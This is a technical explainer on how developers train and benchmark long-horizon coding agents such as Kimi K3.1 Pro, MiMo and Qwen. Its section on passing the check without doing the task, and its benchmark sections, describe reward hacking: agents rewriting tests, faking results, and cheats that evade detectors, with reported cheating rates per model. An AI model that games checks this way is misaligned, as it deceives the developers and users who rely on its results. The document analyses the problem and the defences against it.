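Every attempt needs its own sandbox, since an agent may delete files, install software or break the machine. K2's system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once, and Kuaishou's runs tens of thousands. DeepSeek has also built a sandbox system, called DeepSeek Elastic Compute. *Sandman* (2026), a paper on a similar service, cites it. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, Moonshot created 51,219,741 sandboxes for K3 from 1,505,678 different disk images. That is about 34 sandboxes per image. The sandbox total differs from the number of training attempts because it includes evaluation runs and because the system can copy a sandbox for grading.

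Moonshot had trouble with containers, the usual lightweight sandbox, because all containers on a machine share the core of its operating system, and aggressive agents caused crashes and deadlocks. Moonshot replaced the containers with microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating system, so an agent can mount disks or even start more virtual machines without affecting other agents on the same machine.

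A sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the model, whose computation can take up about 98% of an attempt. In a two-hour attempt, the sandbox may work for less than two and a half minutes. Moonshot's AgentENV software can save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and resume it in 49, and a paused sandbox uses no processor time or memory. For short tasks, setup time probably matters more than waiting time. *NitroBox* is based on evidence that creating, running and resetting containers takes up a significant share of the time spent generating attempts.

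Pausing attempts also keeps chips busy. Attempts at long tasks vary widely in length, and most of the chips would be idle if every training step waited for the slowest one. Moonshot already let K2's unfinished attempts carry over into the next training step. For K3, it stops generating once a set share of the attempts is complete, updates the weights, and then resumes the others. To resume an attempt, the system has to save the text so far and everything inside the sandbox, including files and running programs. The abstract of the Kimi K3 report lists these "persistent rollout and sandbox states" among the advances that made training on million-token tasks possible.

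Several versions of the model contribute to an attempt that resumes this way. If the attempt fails, the cause may be an early decision that the current version would no longer make. Moonshot limits this effect by penalizing the model, token by token, for moving too far from the probabilities it used when generating the text.

Xiaomi put the cost of reinforcement learning for MiMo-V2.6-Pro at about $2.62 million for a run of less than six days. It attributed 43.5% of that to training, 43.8% to generating attempts and 12.7% to grading them. Each attempt cost about $3.50, including 44 cents for grading, so a task on which all 16 attempts fail the same way wastes about $56.

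### Getting something out of failure

The simplest remedy is partial credit, which scores an attempt by the share of checks it passed instead of 1 or 0. Xiaomi tried a version of this with a small reasoning model, basing the reward for code on the difficulty of the tests so that fewer problems would yield no signal (LLM-Core Xiaomi, *MiMo*, 2025).

Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but four pass three checks out of ten and the other four pass only one. The mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the model can learn from a task it has never completed. It would get the same advantages if four attempts passed every check and four passed none, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and so treats a small difference within a group like a large one. K2's formula would give ±0.1 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second. GRPO's approach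 is acceptable if a program counted the checks, but if a language model gave the scores, a small difference may be noise.

Many tasks, such as writing and answering open questions, have no tests that can score the result. For these, Moonshot had K2 act as a critic, comparing pairs of its own answers against written rubrics. Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that have a definite answer, hoping that its accuracy there would carry over to matters of judgement.

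Researchers at Tencent and Fudan University combined both kinds of check for office work in *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026). Their system, WorkForge, gives each task an average of about 22 criteria. A program checks facts such as an exact value in a spreadsheet, and a language model scores the rest from 0 to 10. To compare the checks, the researchers selected three sets of 1,000 trajectories, one by the program's score, one by the language model's score and one by the average of both, and fine-tuned a model on each set. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional tasks, the models scored 10.9, 11.2 and 15.4 respectively. The sets are small, but the result makes sense if each kind of check misses faults that the other catches. The experiment used the scores to choose demonstrations, so it doesn't show how well they would work as rewards in reinforcement learning,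 where the model can exploit them.

A curriculum keeps the tasks at a level where the model succeeds some of the time, and makes them harder as it improves. Kuaishou made its tasks more complex as it scaled up training. The attempts in a group also need to differ from one another, or there is nothing to compare. Moonshot made K2's choices more random at the start of training and less random later. The Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi publishes the data and code behind its K2-Horizon models, which are unrelated to Moonshot's K2. When it trained the smallest of them, with 0.9 billion parameters, on mathematics, the model's choices lost nearly all their randomness, so the team had to alternate between mathematics and programming (the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026)).

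A curriculum needs many tasks of every length, each with a reliable check. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun et al., 2026) generates such tasks from records of real tool use. It links two tools when the second used a value that the first had returned, when both acted on the same object, or when the second succeeded after the first had failed. It finds these links with fixed rules rather than a language model's judgment. The system then follows links at random, executing each tool call as it goes. If a chain runs to the end, the system turns it into a written request and a set of checks, and keeps the task only if the chain passes those checks when replayed from the start. Every task therefore has at least one known solution, and longer chains produce longer tasks.

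Dong and colleagues report that training on these tasks raised the average score of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on seven tool-use tests from 44.6 to 56.6. A much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, went from 23.0 to 41.0 by imitating demonstrations, and reinforcement learning, the more expensive stage, then added only 2.2 points. However, the tests involve the same kind of work as the training tasks, which favours imitation.

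The WorkForge results suggest that such gains shrink when a model has already had good post-training. On GDPval, a test of professional work, a base model without post-training improved by 28 points, while a finished model of similar size improved by three. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes a related argument in Moonshot's K3 report. Moonshot says open labs had made quick progress in reinforcement learning and agent work, but most of their models stayed at around a trillion parameters, so they were converging on one another and falling further behind the best closed models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, puts more weight on processing long contexts efficiently. K3 can't settle whether size was holding open models back, because Moonshot changed size and training together.

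### Many specialists, one model

Training one model on everything at once can improve its programming but make its writing worse. Several laboratories therefore train separate specialist models from the same starting point, then combine them.

Moonshot trained nine models for K3, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. It set the effort level by giving each problem a token budget, with a reward of −1 for exceeding it. Moonshot started with the largest budget and reduced it step by step to produce the lower-effort models.

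To merge them, Moonshot used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a technique that Xiaomi had introduced in LLM-Core Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026). The final model, the student, attempts a task itself. The specialist for that domain and effort level then reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to choose each token. The reward for a token is:

log(π_teacher / π_student)

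with a cap on extreme values. A token to which the student gave 20% and the teacher 60% earns log 3 ≈ +1.1. One to which the student gave 50% and the teacher 5% earns log 0.1 ≈ −2.3. A failed attempt of 130,000 tokens thus provides 130,000 separate pieces of feedback, where ordinary reinforcement learning provides one. And since the student reads corrections to its own attempts, it gets practice with its own mistakes, which imitation of ready-made demonstrations doesn't offer. All nine teachers were Moonshot's own models, so this is a different matter from the disputed practice of distilling a competitor's.

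| Model | Specialists | How the developer combined them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9 (three domains, three effort levels) | On-policy distillation | *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* |
| KAT-Coder-V2 | 5 (software engineering, web coding, terminal, web search, general) | On-policy distillation | *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* |
| Solar Open 2 | 12 domains | On-policy distillation | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* |
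| K2-Horizon, 375B | 5 (search, knowledge work, tool use, science, instruction following) | Merging of weights, then fine-tuning | *K2-Horizon* |

The K2-Horizon team combined the specialists' weights directly. This took a few minutes and preserved most of each specialist's gains, but it left gaps. The team spent 8.6 days on fine-tuning and 4.7 days on reinforcement learning.

Distillation transfers only skills that a teacher model already has. If no specialist ever completed a 1,000-step job, the student can't learn to do so through distillation, so groups without a success are still a problem when training the specialists.

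### Training for a particular harness

A model also learns the conventions of the harness it trains in, such as the names of the tools and the format for an edit. The WorkForge researchers fine-tuned one model on 8,000 trajectories from Claude Code and another on 8,000 from OpenClaw, another agent harness. In a test run in Claude Code, the model trained on Claude Code trajectories scored 24.2 and the other scored 16.1. In a test run in OpenClaw, the OpenClaw-trained model led by 6.2 points. The researchers used a different test in each harness, so some of the reversal may come from the tests.

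Moonshot tries to prevent such dependence by varying the harness during training. It built K3's training harness from interchangeable parts that can reproduce Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, OpenClaw or its own Kimi Code, and it assigns different configurations to different groups of tasks. *LEGO-RL* instead runs the real harness, unmodified, inside the sandbox, and a proxy between the harness and the model records every call for the trainer. The K2-Horizon team dealt with the problem last, when it found that its merged model handled unfamiliar harness formats badly and added demonstrations of them to the fine-tuning.

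On long jobs, it matters a lot whether the model gets its own earlier reasoning back. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before each action, and a harness may delete it later to save space. In the invoice job, the discovery that the refund code depended on the old rounding might appear only there. If a model always had its earlier reasoning in training but loses it in use, its input becomes a list of actions without the reasons for them, which it was never trained on. This probably explains Moonshot's warning that K3 can become unstable when a harness drops the reasoning. However, keeping all of it fills the context window sooner.

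A long job eventually fills the context window. The harness then compacts the context, replacing older text with a summary, usually written by the model. A summary that omits the instruction not to change the tests can ruin the job hours later. If compaction happens during training, the summary's tokens receive the same advantage as the rest of the attempt, so useful summaries become more likely without anyone grading them. However, the feedback is slow and noisy, because a good summary followed by an unrelated mistake counts as a bad one. Context management is one of the parts of the harness that Moonshot can vary. Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the predecessor of V2.6, to manage memory and context over hundreds or thousands of tool calls, and its coding harness has a separate subagent that writes checkpoints.

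A main agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, which are copies of the same model or other models. With Kimi K2.5's Agent Swarm feature, the model itself decides how to split a task into different sub-problems and runs them in parallel (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). An agent comparing ten suppliers could give one supplier to each subagent. Each subagent fills its own context with web pages and returns a short answer, so the main agent's context stays small, and the job takes about as long as its slowest part.

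Splitting a job does not by itself make it more reliable. Ten parts of 30 steps each, at 99% per step, all succeed 5% of the time, the same as one chain of 300 steps. But the main agent can check each part and repeat the bad ones. If it recognises every failure and allows one retry per part, the chance of completing the job rises to about 50%. It may miss some failures, though, because a wrong answer about a supplier may look just like a right one. Training has a similar problem. When the final report is wrong, the reward alone doesn't show whether the error came from the split, one of the ten subagents, or the agent that combined their answers.

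### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent that rewrites the failing refund test gets the same reward as one that corrects the refund code, unless something besides the tests checks the result. Satisfying the check without doing the task is called reward hacking. A model can learn to do this without intending to cheat, because if one attempt happens to pass this way, that attempt has a positive advantage and training makes the behaviour more common.

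A weak check does the most harm on hard tasks, which are the ones laboratories most want to train on. On the 1,000-step job, an honest attempt succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. If one try in 1,000 happens to find a way to fool the check, cheats outnumber honest successes by 23 to one, and most of what the model learns from the task is how to cheat. In a group of 16, a cheat that is the only "success" gets an advantage of +3.87.

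Developers protect the check in several ways. WorkForge never shows the agent the solution plan or the grading criteria. AgentENV can give the grader a disposable copy of the finished sandbox, so grading doesn't affect the original. For K2, Moonshot added a check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For K3, it also wrote penalties for specific tricks, though these cover only the tricks that someone has already noticed. In tasks that ask for faster code for AI chips, for example, the scoring penalises agents for gaining speed by storing the answers to inputs they have seen before or by calculating less precisely. A web project gets no credit if it fails to build or only fakes the result.

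Xiaomi puts more effort into grading. *MiMo-V2.6* lists safeguards against reward hacking and describes "groupwise agentic grading" as one of three ways the company scaled up training. The name suggests that agents grade the attempts at a task as a group. A grader that can open files and compare 16 solutions is more likely than a script that only counts passes to notice that one of them passed by deleting a test. But the grader is also a model, so training rewards any solution that persuades it, even an incorrect one.

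TechNode's *Xiaomi livestreams MiMo-V2.6 reinforcement-learning runs* (2026) reports that Xiaomi also livestreamed the training of both V2.6 models. This is unusually open, but the reward curve rises in the same way whether the model is getting better at the tasks or at fooling the checks. To tell which, outsiders would need the trajectories themselves, or at least a measured rate of cheating.

Suppose a developer reports that it detected cheating in less than 2% of trajectories. If it used the same detector throughout the run, the figure would show that the kinds of cheating the detector recognises had not become dominant. A successful trick can spread quickly once training rewards it. In a run the size of Xiaomi's, though, 2% would still be about 15,000 trajectories. Cheating's share of rewarded attempts also matters more than its share of all attempts. If 10% of attempts earn a reward,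 and these include the 2% that cheat, then a fifth of the rewarded attempts are cheating.

The reported rate also depends on how many cheats the detector misses. If it catches half of them, the true rate is twice the reported one. A developer can estimate the share it misses by planting known cheats among the trajectories and counting how many the detector finds, or by having people read a random sample. Finding no cheats in a sample of 300 would put the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but at 130,000 tokens per trajectory, people would have to read 39 million tokens.

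Using the detector during training creates a further problem. If every cheat it catches scores zero, only the cheats it misses still earn a positive advantage, so training favours them. The rate of detected cheating can then fall because the model cheats less, or because it cheats in ways the detector doesn't recognise. Auditing the finished model with a different method, on tasks from outside the training set, would help to distinguish the two. The K2-Horizon team audits its finished models for reward hacking. It also publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints, so others can look for when a particular cheat first appeared.

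## Results on tasks that take hours or days

Developers usually introduce a model for long tasks by showing a few projects it has finished. Xiaomi asked MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, to write a compiler for a Peking University course assignment. Xiaomi estimates that the assignment takes a computer science student several weeks. The Decoder's *Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.5-Pro takes aim at Claude Opus* reports that the model finished in 4.3 hours with 672 tool calls, and that its compiler passed all 233 hidden tests, up from 137 for the first version. While reorganising the code later, the model broke something that had worked, then found and fixed the fault itself.

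This is good evidence that MiMo-V2.5-Pro can write a working compiler. Under the chain formula, an agent that does lasting damage in 1% of its steps would complete 672 steps without any about once in 860 attempts. Unless Xiaomi made hundreds of attempts, the model must have left errors unrepaired in far fewer than 1% of its steps.

A success that the developer chose to publish doesn't show how often the model fails. A model that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, and the developer can publish only that one. Even if Xiaomi had announced a single attempt beforehand and it had succeeded, the true success rate could be as low as 5% (at 95% confidence). Developers also choose the projects and can drop any that went badly. Students often post their coursework online, so the model may have seen solutions to this assignment in training.

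In longer demonstrations, it can be unclear what would count as failure. The Decoder reports that Qwen3.8-Max opened 151 issues (entries in the task list) and 127 pull requests (proposed changes) during the 16 days it spent on its command-line tool. These numbers measure activity, and an agent that kept breaking and repairing the same feature would also open many of both.

In another Alibaba demonstration, which is easier to judge, Qwen3.8-Max took about five days to reproduce all six main results of a research paper on choosing training data, starting without any code. It then tried 18 ideas of its own and beat the paper's method by 2.7 points on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The reproduction is more impressive than this gain, which is less than the 3.3 points that one AIME24 problem is worth. The best of 18 ideas will also look good partly by luck. If scores varied from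 run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of 18 ideas with no real effect would appear about 2.7 points better on average.

Moonshot's longest demonstration for Kimi K3 was a chip design. Moonshot reports that in a single 48-hour run, K3 used open-source design tools to lay out a 4 mm² chip with 1.46 million standard cells (small ready-made circuits), intended to run a tiny language model. The design met its timing target at 100 MHz. Design tools check timing strictly, so K3 couldn't have passed that step merely by claiming success. The chip produced over 8,700 tokens per second, but only in simulation, and Moonshot itself calls the work an early proof of concept.

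### What the benchmarks ask

A benchmark fixes its tasks beforehand and counts failures as well as successes. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 software tasks that they estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. One is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running software across many machines, in a different programming language. About 3,600 tests check the result. Agents get 2 to 10 hours, depending on the task, and are not told the limit. Scoring is all or nothing. For some tasks, such as building a copy of the chat program Slack, a second agent also clicks through the finished product, and the work must pass both this check and the tests.

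Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness, five times on each task. Each combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. The team classified 526 of the failures. In 42% the agent submitted code that didn't work, in 31% it ran out of time, and in 15% it tried to cheat. In most of the rest, it stopped too early or checked its work badly. All but two of the 526 showed signs that the agent had tested its work inadequately, so better testing would probably have revealed many of the faults. Some agents also got stuck, and one made 877 identical tool calls in a row. Among attempts at the same task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most succeeded 8.3% of the time.

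In 10.2% of all attempts, the agent submitted something designed to fool the checks. The rate ranged from 26% for GPT-5.5 to 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and none for MiniMax M2.7. The checks caught every case the researchers identified, but the researchers can't rule out cheating that left no trace, which could have inflated some scores.

Terminal-Bench uses the same task format as SWE-Marathon, with a written instruction, a sandboxed computer and an automatic check of the final state. Version 4.0 tests coding agents on real-world work at the command line, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. In Moonshot's July 2026 comparison on version 2.1, all six models scored between 82.7 and 88.8, which made them hard to tell apart. K3 scored 88.3 in that comparison. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, scored lower on version 4.0, at 65.7, because that version is harder.

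In ProgramBench, an agent receives a finished program and its user documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way. It can run the original but can't read it, and it has no internet access. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *ProgramBench*, built 200 such tasks, ranging from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median of 770 hidden tests per program. They report three measures:

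- the share of programs for which the rebuilt version passes every test
- the share for which it passes at least 95%
- the average share of tests passed

The same work can score very differently depending on the measure. A rebuilt program that passes 740 of 770 tests has a 96% pass rate and counts as a success if the threshold is 95%, but as a failure if it must pass every test. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, none fully rebuilt any program. The best, Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs.

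PostTrainBench tests agents on training models rather than writing software. The agent gets an Nvidia H100 chip, has to improve small language models through post-training, and is scored on how well those models then perform.

Scores on FrontierSWE and GDPval-AA are relative. FrontierSWE consists of 17 open-ended engineering projects that take hours to dozens of hours. An evaluation guide from NxCode calls its score "dominance", and the score does seem to depend on which other models are compared. In June 2026, Z.ai reported 74.4 for GLM-5.2, one point behind Claude Opus 4.8. In July, Moonshot recalculated the scores with the official script. *Kimi K3 for Coding (2026)*, a blog post by the vendor Seawork, gives the recalculated scores as 67.3 for GLM-5.2 and 66.7 for Opus 4.8. Both scores had fallen and GLM-5.2 had moved ahead of Opus 4.8, probably because stronger models had joined the comparison.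 In the same table, Claude Fable 5 led with 86.6, ahead of Kimi K3 with 81.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 71.3.

GDPval-AA is Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, a test of professional work. It compares the work of two models at a time and uses the results to calculate Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated *D* points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, so a 20-point lead means winning about 53% and a 273-point lead about 83%. The ratings don't measure whether the winning work was good enough to use.

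### K3.1 Pro against the closed models

Moonshot published the following scores when it launched K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and ITHome reproduces them. All the models ran at maximum reasoning effort. According to news.at, the results are Moonshot's own and nobody had independently checked them at launch. In July, Moonshot copied K3's scores on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, another office-work test, from Artificial Analysis, and it may have done the same for K3.1 Pro. It is unconfirmed who ran the tests on Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

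| Benchmark | Score | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Source of K3.1 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | % | 65.7 | 66.4 | 58.2 | Moonshot |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | % | 38.1 | 63.3 | 68.1 | Moonshot |
| SWE-Marathon v1.1 | % | 51.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 | Moonshot |
| ProgramBench | % | 31.5 | 65.0 | 50.0 | Moonshot |
| PostTrainBench v1.2 | points | 36.5 | 43.8 | 41.9 | Moonshot |
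| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Elo | 1846 | 1866 | 1573 | Possibly Artificial Analysis |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Elo | 1678 | 1803 | 1569 | Possibly Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | % | 61.2 | 58.5 | 66.5 | Moonshot, on its own private test |

K3.1 Pro practically ties with Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDPval-AA and leads by 5.4 points on SWE-Marathon, but completes about half as much of ProgramBench. The SWE-Marathon lead could be due to chance. The benchmark has 20 tasks, so each is worth five points, and if each model made five attempts per task, as in the original study, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about seven points.

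K3.1 Pro trails Opus 5.5 by 33.5 points on ProgramBench, far too large a gap to be noise. K3.1 Pro's score is almost certainly not comparable with the 77.8 that Moonshot reported in July for K3, the older model it was trained from, because the two scores seem to use different measures. NxCode calls the 77.8 a "raw pass rate", which is consistent with the average share of tests passed. In the October table, five of the six models' scores are multiples of 0.5, as percentages of 200 programs would be, and the sixth, 29.1, matches 58 out of 199. The October scores therefore probably give the share of programs that passed every test, or at least 95% of tests. If so, K3.1 Pro rebuilt 63 programs and Opus 5.5 rebuilt 130.

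In July, K3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol (77.6) and Fable 5 (76.8), apparently on average pass rate. Two models can have similar average pass rates but very different scores on a stricter measure if one tends to get a few features wrong in many programs while the other finishes most programs completely. K3.1 Pro may therefore be losing points near the end of a task, when an agent has to look for behaviour it has missed.

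### Tests in a shared harness

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 77 command-line tasks, giving each model three hours per task. All but the two Gemini models ran in the same harness, Terminus-2. A program checked progress every 30 minutes and gave partial credit, and a model passed a task if it earned at least 95% of the available credit. The October 2026 results include K3 but not K3.1 Pro or any Anthropic model.

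| Model | Tasks passed, of 77 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 41.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 22.1% |
| Tencent Hy4 | 15 | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | 15.6% |

In Moonshot's July table, K3 trailed GPT-5.6 Sol by only half a point on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but here GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost twice as many tasks as K3. The harness may have lowered K3's score, since K3 is sensitive to dropped reasoning. But the breakdown by type of task suggests that K3 is also weak at working out what a program does from examples. In 30 of the tasks, the agent sees six examples of how a scientific or engineering program behaves and must write one that also handles three hidden cases. Astra passed 24 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol 18, while no other model passed more than nine. These tasks therefore account for at least 15 of the 20-task gap between Astra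 and K3. ProgramBench, where K3.1 Pro does badly, also requires an agent to work out what a program does by watching it.

On the other 47 tasks, the open models were closer. GPT-5.6 Sol earned 57% of the available credit, Astra 54% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash 53%. K3 had the highest average of any model on tasks about systems, performance and security.

Tencent employees led the study, and Tencent's own Hy4 tied for fourth place. Hy4 took 141 seconds per step, compared with 23 for MiniMax M3, and would have come ninth under a one-hour limit. The researchers disclose this and say they chose three hours because of cost. Results under a time limit depend partly on how fast the model is run. For open-weight models, that speed depends on the hosting company, so a slow host can lower a capable model's score. In SWE-Marathon, the closed models ran on their developers' own services and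 the open ones ran through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models.

One outside test supports Moonshot's own figures. K3 scored 67.5 on the programming benchmark DeepSWE when Moonshot ran the model in its own harness, Kimi Code, and 67.3 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent.

### Agent Arena

The main outside evidence on K3.1 Pro comes from Agent Arena, a leaderboard run by the company Arena. It is based on people using agents on Arena's site for their own work, such as software engineering and financial analysis. On 5 November 2026 ITHome reported that K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall. The ranking used more than 17,500 long sessions.

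Arena randomly assigns the parts of the agent, including the main model, any subagents and elements of the harness, and estimates how much each choice changes the outcome. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, because users who picked their own models might give the hardest jobs to the strongest one, which would then fail more often than a weaker model with easy jobs. On Arena's older leaderboards, users instead vote between two answers.

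Arena estimates each model's effect on the success rate for several signals and combines these effects into a "net improvement" over the average. For example, if 60% of all sessions succeed on a signal, but 65% of sessions that happened to get a particular model do, that model's effect is +5 points. K3.1 Pro's net improvement was +5.1%, up from +0.9% for K3. This score is not the percentage of jobs the model completes, or even how many more it completes than average, because most of the signals measure something other than job completion.

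According to Arena, one signal counts a task as a success if the user's praise outnumbers their complaints. Another, steerability, records whether users who correct the agent accept its fix. A third measures how the agent recovers from failed commands. K3.1 Pro improved most on recovery, scoring +7.9% compared with K3's −4.5%, the best result of any open model. It also led the open models on steerability, with +6.5%. It came only fourth among them, with +3.9%, on explicit user confirmation that the task was done, which is the signal closest to measuring completion.

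One advantage of the method is that no developer can prepare for the exact tasks. But users can praise a financial model without noticing a wrong formula in it, whereas hidden tests would catch the mistake at once. Arena's users also may not submit tasks as long or as hard as rewriting Kubernetes.

### How much the harness matters

The clearest comparison comes from WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with the command line. Its developers ran Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in four harnesses each, and *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) reproduces the percentages of tasks passed.

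| Harness | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 41.2 | 14.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 13.2 | 35.1 |
| OpenClaw | 35.1 | 33.3 |
| Hermes Agent | 28.1 | 31.6 |

The Anthropic model beats GPT-5.5 by 26 points in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, but loses to it by 22 points in OpenAI's harness. The two models are within four points of each other in the two harnesses that belong to neither company. A test run only in Claude Code would have made GPT-5.5 look much weaker at this work.

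Running each model in its own developer's harness avoids that problem and is closer to how customers use the models. But it compares products, so some of the difference may come from software that anyone could put around another model. Moonshot's July figures mixed methods. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, it ran K3 in Kimi Code and listed each competitor's best score in any harness, which is fairly generous to the competitors. For SWE-Marathon, it ran K3 and the Claude models in Claude Code.

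A better harness can also improve a model's results without further training. Ma and colleagues at Alibaba split the agent into three roles, all played by the same model. A manager keeps a written record of the task and assigns the next piece of work. An executor does that piece, starting with an empty context. An auditor, which isn't allowed to change anything, then inspects the files or the screen, and the manager marks work as complete only if the audit supports it.

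With this arrangement, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus scored 77.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, up from 69.7 in Claude Code alone. That gain of 7.5 points is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six models in Moonshot's July comparison on that test. Qwen's score on WeaveBench rose from 51.8 to 80.7, but these scores aren't comparable with those in the table above, because Ma and colleagues gave their agents administrator rights and the benchmark's developers did not. Opus 4.7's score rose from 20.0 to 34.3 on 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a test of desktop work. The audits probably help because they catch errors that the agent would otherwise build on, though they also use more computation.

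The harness also affects how many tokens agents use and how they fail. In SWE-Marathon, GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per attempt in Terminus 2 and 4.8 million in Codex. Cheating accounted for 57% of its classified failures in Terminus 2 and 24% in Codex.

Other results suggest that scores can depend less on the harness. K3's two DeepSWE scores are nearly identical, and Alibaba reports similar scores for Qwen3.8-Max in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex. Both developers varied the harness during training, which may have made their models less dependent on any particular one. However, Alibaba's comparison is self-reported, and K3 is still sensitive to lost reasoning, so such training doesn't remove every dependence on the harness.

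### Hardware, versions and fallbacks

Moonshot ran some tests on Nvidia's H20, a slower chip than the H100 that the benchmarks specify. On PostTrainBench, K3, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the H20, while the scores for GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 came from official runs on the H100. An agent with a slower chip can do less training in the same time, so the H20 probably put K3 at a disadvantage against the older models.

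The difficulty of a SWE-Marathon task can depend on the chip used. One task requires a piece of code from a protein-folding model to run within 10,400 microseconds on an H100. Moonshot had to set new speed requirements for the H20, and how strict they are affects how hard the task is. Only four of the original 20 tasks use such a chip, so these changes can move a score by at most 20 points.

The 13.0 for GLM-5.2 in Moonshot's SWE-Marathon table came from Z.ai, whose own comparison gave Opus 4.8 about twice that score, or roughly 26. That is consistent with the 30% ceiling that Desai and colleagues found. Moonshot's own run gave Opus 4.8 a score of 40.0, so its table shows Opus 4.8 scoring about three times as much as GLM-5.2 rather than twice as much. GLM-5.3's 42.5 in the October table is also hard to interpret. It is more than three times GLM-5.2's score from a few months earlier, but some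 of the increase probably comes from the different version and set-up.

Safety filters complicate the scores of closed models, because when a filter flags a request as risky, the service may pass it to another model. By Moonshot's count, Fable 5 fell back in this way on 35% of SWE-Marathon tasks, which would be seven of the 20. It scored 35.0. If it failed all seven tasks because of the fallbacks and would otherwise have completed them, its score without the filter would be 70. If the fallbacks made no difference, it would still be 35. K3's 42.0 lies between the two, so the comparison can't establish which model is more capable. A customer with the same tasks would run into the same filter, though, so 35.0 is the relevant figure for them. The October table labels the scores of all three closed Western models "with fallback", but ITHome doesn't report how often they fell back.

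A laboratory can train a model for the kind of work that a benchmark contains. Marathoner's developers trained it specifically for very long tasks, and it has only nine billion parameters. *Marathoner* (2026) reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on both FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon, without any optimisation for particular benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a weak comparison here, since it submitted cheats in 22% of its SWE-Marathon attempts. Still, a model as small as Marathoner can't match Google's in general knowledge, so a good part of these scores must depend on habits such as persistence and testing, which training can instil fairly cheaply. Desai and colleagues also published their agents' full trajectories in June 2026, so any model trained since then may have learned from attempts at the tasks it is tested on.

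## How many months open models trail closed ones

Arguments about open models are usually about how far they trail closed ones in time, which a difference in scores doesn't show. An open model's lag is the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least as high and its own release. If an open model released in September scores 60, and the first closed model to score at least 60 came out in April, the lag is five months.

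The lag in months can stay constant while the gap in points grows. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, 104 in July, 112 the next January and 124 the next July, and open models reach each score six months later. The lag stays at six months, but the gap grows from 4 points to 8 and then 12 because the closed models' progress is speeding up. It would be fair to say either that open models are falling further behind, measured in points, or that they are keeping pace, measured in months.

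Researchers can measure the lag only for scores that open models have already reached. They must forecast how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. If that takes unusually long, the lag statistics won't reflect it until open models have matched that model's score.

### Many benchmarks, one scale

The lag on a single benchmark depends a lot on which benchmark it is, so several organisations combine many. The research institute Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which treats models like students and benchmarks like exams. Each model *m* has an ability C_m, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty D_b and a slope a_b. The expected score is:

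score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b(C_m − D_b)))

Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together, so it can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the slope is 1 on two benchmarks. Model A scores 73% on the first, which puts its ability one unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model B scores 50% on the first and 73% on the second, and model C scores 50% on the second. B is then one unit below A, and C is one unit below B. This puts A two units above the second benchmark's difficulty, so it should score about 88% there, even though it was never tested on it. The formula also accounts for saturation, since going from 88% to 95% takes as much extra ability as going from 50% to 73%.

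In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the closed frontier by four months on average since January, with an average gap of 8 points. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

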